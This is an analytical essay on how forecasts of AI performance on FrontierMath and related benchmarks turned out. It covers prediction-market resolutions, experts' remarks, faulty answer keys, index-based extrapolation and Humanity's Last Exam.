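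The index forecast was close by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Barry and Lee. The old trend would have given about 167. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, 7 points above what Cotra expected for FrontierMath and only 2 points above the figure the index implied. Even a perfect model would have scored below both predicted scores on the original version, because too many of the answer keys were wrong.

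### How the 85% markets come out

The first of the 85% questions to close was on Metaculus, and asked whether a model would score above 85% before 2026. No model came near that score in 2025, and Metaculus resolved the question to "no". The answers to the questions with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 depend on whether the corrected version counts.

Barnett's rules for the before-2028 market on Manifold refer to "the FrontierMath benchmark" without specifying a version. On a plain reading, Epoch's score of 87% for Claude Fable 5 meets the rules, since Epoch maintains the benchmark and treats the corrected version as an update to it. Barnett can still decide otherwise.

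Bayesian's before-2027 market on Manifold is harder to judge. The trader Eric Neyman asked what would happen if FrontierMath changed, and suggested using the original benchmark "modulo small tweaks/corrections". Bayesian answered that only the original would count. They were discussing whether a harder tier might be added, so it is unclear whether Bayesian meant to exclude repairs to the existing problems. A repaired problem is arguably still the original problem, but changes to 42% of the set are hardly small tweaks.

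The Brier scores show how much depends on this decision. If a trader gave 62% to an event and it happens, the score is (0.62 − 1)² = 0.144. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.62² = 0.384. The table applies the same calculation to other prices, including one from Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*

| Question | Date of price | Probability | Brier score if the corrected version counts ("yes") | Brier score if only the original counts ("no") |
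|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% before 2028 | Around launch | 62% | 0.144 | 0.384 |
| Above 85% before 2028 | Mid-2025 | 58% | 0.176 | 0.336 |
| Above 85% before 2027 | December 2024 | 29% | 0.504 | 0.084 |
| Above 85% before 2027 | Spring 2026 | 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 |
| Above 80% before 2027 | Spring 2026 | 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 |

If the corrected version counts, the commenter's 62% from launch was a good forecast, and the traders of spring 2026 did worse than 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%. If only the original version counts, the traders did better than the commenter.

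The price of the before-2027 market had hardly changed in more than a year. It was 29% before o3, when the record was 2%, and 35% in spring 2026, when the record was at least 40%. Models' scores had risen a lot, but much less time remained.

One account marked as a bot bet "no" on Manifold, citing Epoch's estimate that models could solve less than 70% of the problems. It concluded that passing 85% would take "a qualitative leap in mathematical reasoning", but Epoch's estimate covered only the models of October 2025. The bot was right that models would struggle to score 85% on the original problems, though the main obstacle was errors in the answer keys. GPT-5.2, which was already available, could solve about two-thirds of the problems once Epoch had corrected them.

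Bayesian had believed that about 10% of the problems contained errors, and so announced a separate market on whether a model would get 85% of the solvable ones. The true error rate was about four times as high, but it would have affected that market much less than one on all the problems.

Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, had a question with a higher threshold. In May 2026 its traders gave a 23% chance to a score of 90% before 2027, shortly after Epoch AI announced that its review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored three points below 90%.

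### The mathematicians' remarks

The remarks made at launch need more interpretation. The table uses the checkable versions set out earlier where the evidence allows a judgement.

| Forecaster | Claim, late 2024 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | The research-level problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | Claude Fable 5 solved at least two-thirds of Tier 3 by June 2026, if the correction left the mix of tiers about the same | Wrong on most readings |
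| Tao | No unassisted research within three to four years | GPT-6 Astra settled two open Erdős conjectures in an automated test in September 2026 | Wrong about proofs, open about choosing problems |
| Gowers | One right answer is well beyond current systems | Nobody has published the list of problems he saw | Cannot be judged |
| Borcherds | AI will not overtake humans at research within a year | It had not done so by late 2025 | Right |
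| Borcherds | It will do so in about ten years | The period runs to the 2030s | Open |
| Poiroux | A higher token limit would raise scores | GPT-5 rose from 25% to 29% with ten times the limit | Probably right |
| Unnamed, in *Calabi-Yau at 50* | Models will not exceed 5% | o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch's test in early 2025 | Wrong |

Tao's "several years" is the most quoted claim, and there is a strong case that it was wrong. Models solved some of the research-level problems within months. According to Murphy and colleagues, o3-mini had solved 5.8% of Tier 3 by March 2025, and OpenAI's own test with more computation had given 28%. Claude Fable 5 passed the halfway mark no later than June 2026, 19 months after FrontierMath's launch, and "several years at least" can hardly mean less than two. GPT-5.4 Pro may have passed it in March, judging by its estimated score on the corrected version. By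 June, models had also solved most of Tier 4, which was supposed to be harder.

Tao was talking about particular problems, though, and some of those could be among the roughly 37 in Tiers 1–3 that Claude Fable 5 failed. Ho also wrote that models can "cheese" some FrontierMath problems, reaching the answer through an informal argument without the intended mathematics, so it is debatable whether a correct answer always means a solved problem. If Tao meant that AI would not do the mathematics behind the problems, the scores alone can't show that he was wrong.

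Experts still disagreed in January 2026 about how difficult a math problem AI could solve. Epoch AI wrote that month that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving extremely hard problems that only top human experts should have been able to solve. In *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (Litt, Burnham and Ho, 2026), from the same month, Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, put the hardest mathematics AI could do at about the level of a contest problem for a strong high-school student. He thought the open problems that AI had solved by then were no harder than a middling or easy IMO problem.

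Litt's judgement supports a generous reading of Tao's remark for the first 14 months, and Borcherds's view that AI would not overtake human researchers within a year. But it is weak support for Tao's "several years", because AI disproved the unit distance conjecture four months later and was settling more of Erdős's open problems by the autumn. Tao's remark was wrong, though his reasons for doubt were sensible and he qualified it with "I think".

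### Whether the survey's hit survives the correction

AI Digest resolved its question using the original version, months before Epoch released the corrected one, so 40.7% is the official outcome. GPT-5.2's 67% on the corrected version is a better measure of what models could do at the end of 2025. The next table compares the same forecasts with both figures.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median or expected score | Error against 40.7% | Error against about 67% |
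|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, before o3 | About 11% | −30 | −56 |
| Besiroglu | 25% | −16 | −42 |
| US public | 27% | −14 | −40 |
| Expert panel | 31% | −10 | −36 |
| Survey, everyone | 40% | −1 | −27 |
| Survey, after o3 | About 51% | +10 | −16 |
| Manifold, mid-2025 | 55% | +14 | −12 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 66% | +25 | −1 |

Every forecast was below the corrected score, so the one furthest above the official score was the closest to the corrected one. Besiroglu's interval contains the official score but not the corrected one. The survey's median is 27 points below the corrected score, a larger error than on Cybench.

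This comparison is unfair to people who extrapolated from earlier scores, because the errors had lowered those scores too. The survey showed respondents a record of 24%, so someone who answered 40% expected it to grow by two-thirds. If the correction raised every score by the same proportion as GPT-5.2's, the starting record would be about 40% and the outcome 67%, which is again growth of about two-thirds. A forecast made this way would be as accurate after the correction as before it.

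The corrected score is the fairer test of forecasts based on the difficulty of the problems. Ho had thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast for 2025, because about three-quarters of the problems were below research level. In the set Epoch used for its scores, that share was only 60%, and GPT-5.2's corrected score of 67% is above it. The corrected score also met Ho's published expectation of more than 50%, which the reported score did not.

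The survey median is therefore good evidence that this group could, with some luck, predict how much a reported score would grow over one year, but much weaker evidence that they knew how many of the problems a model could solve. If respondents believed Epoch's early estimate that 5% of the problems had errors, a forecast of 40% meant solving about 42% of the error-free problems. GPT-5.2 could solve about 67% of them. Respondents underestimated both the models and the number of problems with errors, and their forecast was close to the reported score because these mistakes almost cancelled out.

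The expert panel's longer forecasts have the same weakness. The median expert expected 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by 2030. Claude Fable 5's 87% on the corrected version passed the 2030 median four and a half years early. But under the rules in Murphy and colleagues, if Epoch alters the problems beyond adding Tier 4, the Forecasting Research Institute will try to have models tested on the set as it stood in April 2025. About 39% of those problems were effectively impossible to get right, so no model is likely to score much more than 60% on that set. If the institute applies that rule, the official outcome for 2030 will fall well short of the experts' 75%, however good the models have become.

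## What makes scores on expert-written tests hard to forecast?

The mathematicians judged FrontierMath by how hard its problems are for people, which poorly predicted when AI would solve them. People who extrapolated from earlier scores relied on numbers that reflected test conditions and faulty answer keys as well as the models' ability. A new training method was also speeding up progress just as people made the first forecasts.

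### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Epoch described FrontierMath problems by how long they take specialists, from hours for many of them to weeks for the hardest in Tier 4. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt argued against treating these times as a scale of difficulty for AI. An IMO contestant has about an hour and a half per problem, but a professional mathematician would often need longer. This is because the contestant knows that a small set of techniques will be enough, while the professional is used to trying everything.

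Litt thought AI models' knowledge makes the time a question takes a human even less informative. A mathematician who is missing a fact needs a lot of reasoning to realise that it might exist and then prove it or look it up. A model that has learned most of the literature already knows the fact and can skip that work. The same question can therefore test reasoning in a person but mostly knowledge in a model. Litt said a person who scored as well on FrontierMath as the models did would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not.

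Epoch rates every problem separately for background knowledge, execution (the amount of careful calculation) and creativity. In the same interview, Epoch's Greg Burnham said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and execution. The creativity rating made no difference, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. The creativity result supports Litt, but the background result does not, because it shows that the models' knowledge of obscure material had limits.

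Litt also doubted that authors can tell when they have written a hard problem. Busy people tend to write problems they already know how to solve, so existing techniques can handle them. Authors working outside their own field may write a problem that is hard for them but easy for a specialist.

When FrontierMath launched, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy saw it as a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for computers, and vice versa. InfoQ's *Epoch AI Unveils FrontierMath* quotes him.

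AI models that can solve expert-level maths problems may still struggle with tasks that people find easy. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes an informal experiment in which Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, gave AI models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored about 40%, though the staff thought people could do the task in well under half an hour. By then, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, despite the faulty answer keys.

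Unsolved problems can mislead in the opposite direction, by seeming harder than they are. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years. The mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that the proof was surprisingly short. Litt thought many problems stay open mainly because few people have time to work on them. He named the M₂₃ problem as one that a large, well-funded effort would solve, and seven months later a team of mathematicians working with AI solved it.

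How hard problems are for humans still helps predict the order in which models will solve them, but not when. By October 2025, models had solved a larger share of the problems in the lower tiers than in the higher ones, and their scores on Tier 4 stayed below those on Tiers 1–3 for most of the following year.

### Reaching an answer without a proof

FrontierMath marks only the final answer, so a solver can leave out the proof, which is often the longest part of a mathematician's work. The last problem of the 2025 IMO shows how much this can save. It asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. A solver with a computer could proceed like this:

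1. Replace 2025 with small numbers and let the computer try every arrangement. Grids with sides of 2, 3 and 4 need 2, 4 and 5 rectangles.
2. Look for a formula. The first two results suggest 2n − 2, but that would give 6 for the third grid, so it is wrong.
3. Study the best 4 × 4 arrangement, which has a 2 × 2 block in the middle and four two-square rectangles around it, like a pinwheel. The same idea works for any grid whose side is a square number k², and it uses k² + 2k − 3 rectangles.
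4. Since 2025 is 45², the answer should be 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112.

The answer is correct and would get full marks on a test like FrontierMath. At the IMO, a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer rectangles, which is much harder. The gold-medal models from Google and OpenAI failed only this problem.

The clearest documented case on FrontierMath involves two Tier 4 problems by Jay Pantone, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's 2025 reviews of other models offer similar evidence. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rated Grok 4 among the best models at "grinding out" answers to school competition problems but saw much room for improvement on proofs. Epoch AI attributed Deep Think's FrontierMath record to background knowledge and precise calculation on short-answer problems.

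Anson Ho said such shortcuts were one reason the tiers misled him when he forecast scores for 2025. But shortcuts can only raise a score, and his forecast was too high, so they can't explain his error. They better explain forecasts that were too low. Even for those forecasts, shortcuts probably affected the timing more than the final result, because the models of autumn 2026 could also write many of the proofs. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems.

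### A change in how companies trained models

The four mathematicians Epoch AI interviewed for FrontierMath's launch did not mention reinforcement learning, although OpenAI had released the first "reasoning models" trained with it two months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

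The FrontierMath results at launch gave the mathematicians little sign that reasoning models would do better than older-style ones. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 1%, lower than two older-style models did. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and it scored 9% when Epoch AI tested it on the February 2025 problem set. A late version of GPT-4o, an older-style model, scored less than 1% on the same set.

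Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and test it on past data. They found that extrapolating the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date as a worst case, just before reasoning models became dominant.

Reasoning models may not account for all of the change. In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The date is uncertain, however, and their method also detected an acceleration in simulations that had none, 38% of the time on average.

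The speed-up may also be larger for tests like FrontierMath than for AI in general. Epoch AI found the speed-up in several measures but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have benefited as much. Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise right answers. Epoch chose problems with answers that a program could check to make grading easy, and this is the kind of problem on which the training improves models most.

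The change in training explains the low forecasts of November and early December 2024 well, but not the later ones. The expert panel of mid-2025 still forecast too low, although reasoning models had been available for nine months. People who answered AI Digest's survey just after o3 forecast too high.

### Work towards prominent tests

AI companies advertise their models with benchmark scores, so they have a reason to work on the tests that people watch. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on that test. Several survey respondents expected fast progress on it for this reason, but the median forecast was 7 points too high.

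The evidence from FrontierMath is also mixed. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had most of the solutions, but results on the held-out problems give little sign that this raised its scores. A company's priorities do seem to affect its results. Anthropic has focused on software, and its Claude models have tended to do better on software engineering, and worse on mathematics, than their general level would suggest. Anthropic's focus had little effect on the forecasts, however, because most forecasting questions about FrontierMath concern the best score by any company's model, and one company that concentrates on mathematics is enough to set a record.

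### Tools, computation and answer keys

Changes in test conditions could move a model's score by more than many forecasters' errors, so a forecaster who predicted the models' ability perfectly could still have missed the score badly. A tenfold token budget added 4 points to GPT-5's score, OpenAI's own setup added about 21 to o3-mini's, and corrected answer keys added about 26 to GPT-5.2's. By comparison, Besiroglu's median forecast for 2025 was 16 points too low.

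Other tests have similar problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and later rewrote a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum Epoch AI calculated from information on the survey page, probably because they had not thought about the maximum.

Forecasters could have known about RE-Bench's limit, but FrontierMath's was hidden, even from Epoch, until the 2026 review.

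### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, another expert-written test, shows which of these forecasting problems also occur outside FrontierMath. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and the rest in subjects from physics to the humanities. The best models scored under 10% at launch.

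"Humanity's Last Exam" said that models could plausibly pass 50% on its test by the end of 2025. In November of that year, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code. The forecast was therefore too high for models without tools but nearly right for models that could use them. Besiroglu's forecast for FrontierMath was too low. Experts who write hard tests do not always underestimate AI, and both forecasts were for a rapid rise from scores near zero.

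In September 2026 the makers published HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. These scores are not comparable with earlier HLE scores because the new set contains only questions the makers selected. Similarly, FrontierMath scores from before its correction are not comparable with those from after it.

The newest models still have more room to improve on this test than on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed by September. One likely reason is that many of the questions depend on specialised facts. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A model can't calculate this or work it out from small cases, so better reasoning helps less.

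Errors affected this test too. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly confirmed this. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the test. If the estimate holds for all questions in these subjects, their errors alone affect about 5% of the whole test.

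The way the makers chose questions may have contributed. They tried each submitted question on leading models, and only those the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes such a filter.

Suppose 1,000 people each submit a question and 50 of the answer keys are wrong. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, filtering out the questions they solve leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, and the reviewers have to find them.

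Epoch used a similar filter for Tier 4, where it paid authors for problems that o4-mini failed to solve. But 38% of Tier 4 problems had errors, compared with 43% of problems in Tiers 1–3, so the filter was probably not the main cause of FrontierMath's errors.

### Asking experts about each tier

An expert who has seen only research-level problems can usefully forecast scores on those, but not on a test that also includes undergraduate-level problems. A forecasting platform could ask for a separate probability for each difficulty tier and combine the answers.

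Suppose an expert expects the best model to solve 80% of Tier 1, 40% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3. With the mix of problems that Epoch announced at launch (25%, 50% and 25%), the overall forecast is

0.25 × 80 + 0.50 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 42.5%.

The same beliefs give 36% with the mix that Epoch actually used for its scores (20%, 40% and 40%). Asking the expert for a separate forecast for each tier would keep this change in the test from looking like the expert's error.

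The mathematicians gave no probabilities, so we can't tell from FrontierMath whether forecasts stated as probabilities would have been accurate. They would probably have been clearer, though. If Tao had given a figure for Tier 3 alone, nobody could have mistaken his remark for a forecast about the whole test.

The tiers are a weak basis for a forecast. In OpenAI's run, o3-mini solved nearly as large a share of Tier 3 problems as of the whole test. Experts might forecast better from the ratings for background and execution, which predicted where models failed.

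### Repeated attempts as an early sign

The share of problems that a model solves at least once in many runs can be a clue to later models' single-run scores. Epoch AI published such figures for three models in October 2025. The table shows when the best single-run score reached each figure on the original version of Tiers 1–3.

| Model | Released | One run | Solved at least once | First single run to score as high |
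|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 19% | 33% in 20 runs | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (38%) |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | 27% | 49% in 16 runs | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 (50%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29% | 46% in 32 runs | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 (50%) |

The delay was seven or eight months each time. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since two end with the same model, but the figures were useful at the time. Within days, a trader on Manifold suggested that others could profit from Epoch's study. Most traders that autumn bet that the year-end score would be below 35%, but it was 40.7%.

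The sign came much later on Tier 4. Models had solved nine of the 48 problems at least once by October 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nine in a single run the next month. The count was 17 in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March. Epoch had far fewer runs to count on Tier 4, and new models kept solving problems that no earlier model had solved.

Epoch used repeated attempts to estimate how many problems were within reach, but the method failed because faulty answer keys probably explain most of the problems that no model had solved. If the key is wrong, a correct answer earns no credit, so the problem looks too hard however many times models attempt it.

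### Extrapolating from a combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's index value, D is the index value at which a model would score 50%, and α controls how steep the curve is. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It is the inverse of the log-odds function, so the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line with C.

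Two scores are enough to draw a rough curve for FrontierMath. In an early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave o1 a value of 140.65 and GPT-5 a value of 150, and the models scored 9% and 25%. Their log-odds are −2.31 and −1.10, so α is about 0.13 and D about 158.5. If the best index value then rises by 14 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the curve gives these forecasts:

| Date | Index on the trend | Forecast score | Best actual score |
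|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 155 | 38% | 40.7%, original version |
| March 2026 | 158 | 49% | 50%, original version |
| June 2026 | 162 | 60% | 87%, corrected version |

The first two forecasts are very close, but they depend on using o1 as the second model. With o3-mini instead, the December forecast would be 36% and the March forecast 44%; with o3, they would be 46% and 61%. The rate of 14 points a year is also based partly on later data, although the index values up to GPT-5 alone give almost the same rate.

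The June forecast is far too low because the curve is based on scores that the errors had reduced. The same curve reaches 90% in about May 2027. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that when the best score was 50%, FrontierMath's own team similarly expected the benchmark to saturate in the next year or two. About three months after GPT-5.4 Pro set that record, Epoch corrected the answer keys and Claude Fable 5 scored 87%.

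An index would have helped much less at launch. The best model had solved about three of some 150 problems, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.7% to 5.7%. On the curve above, those rates are 17 index points apart, or more than a year of progress. Ho and colleagues also note that their method probably overestimates a new benchmark's difficulty when nearly all scores on it are close to zero.

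Even forecasters who knew the exact shape of the curve would have had to choose a trend, and they could have chosen the wrong one. Starting from the best index value of September 2024, the older rate of 6 points a year leads to about 13% on FrontierMath in December 2025, while the new rate of 14 points a year leads to about 36%. The lower figure is close to the median in AI Digest's survey before o3.

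### Rules that fix the test conditions

Clear rules ensure that a forecast and its outcome refer to the same thing, though they don't make anyone better at predicting AI progress. The 85% questions on Manifold lack such rules, so their outcomes may depend on whether the corrected version counts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's rules favour the April 2025 problem set. Fixing the version in advance makes the outcome clear but keeps the faulty answer keys. Using whichever version is current avoids this, but forecasters then also have to predict how Epoch will change the test. A platform could ask about both the fixed version and the current one. If Epoch changed the problems, it could run the same older model on both versions, as it did with GPT-5.2, to show how much of a rise in scores came from the correction.

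Rules on computation need to be simple enough to apply. AI Digest's cost rule was hard to apply because the organisers had to guess what o3 had cost. Epoch's standard tools and limit of 1,000,000 tokens are easier to check, though a company's model may score higher with a different setup. Naming Epoch as the tester would also settle which setup counts, but the result would have to wait until Epoch ran the model.

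A question about an index needs the same care, because Epoch AI recalculates all the values when it adds data, and even old models' scores can change. It put o3 at about 144 in an early edition and at 147 in a later one, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the recent rate. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official values at the end of the year. If Epoch changes what the scores mean, the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.
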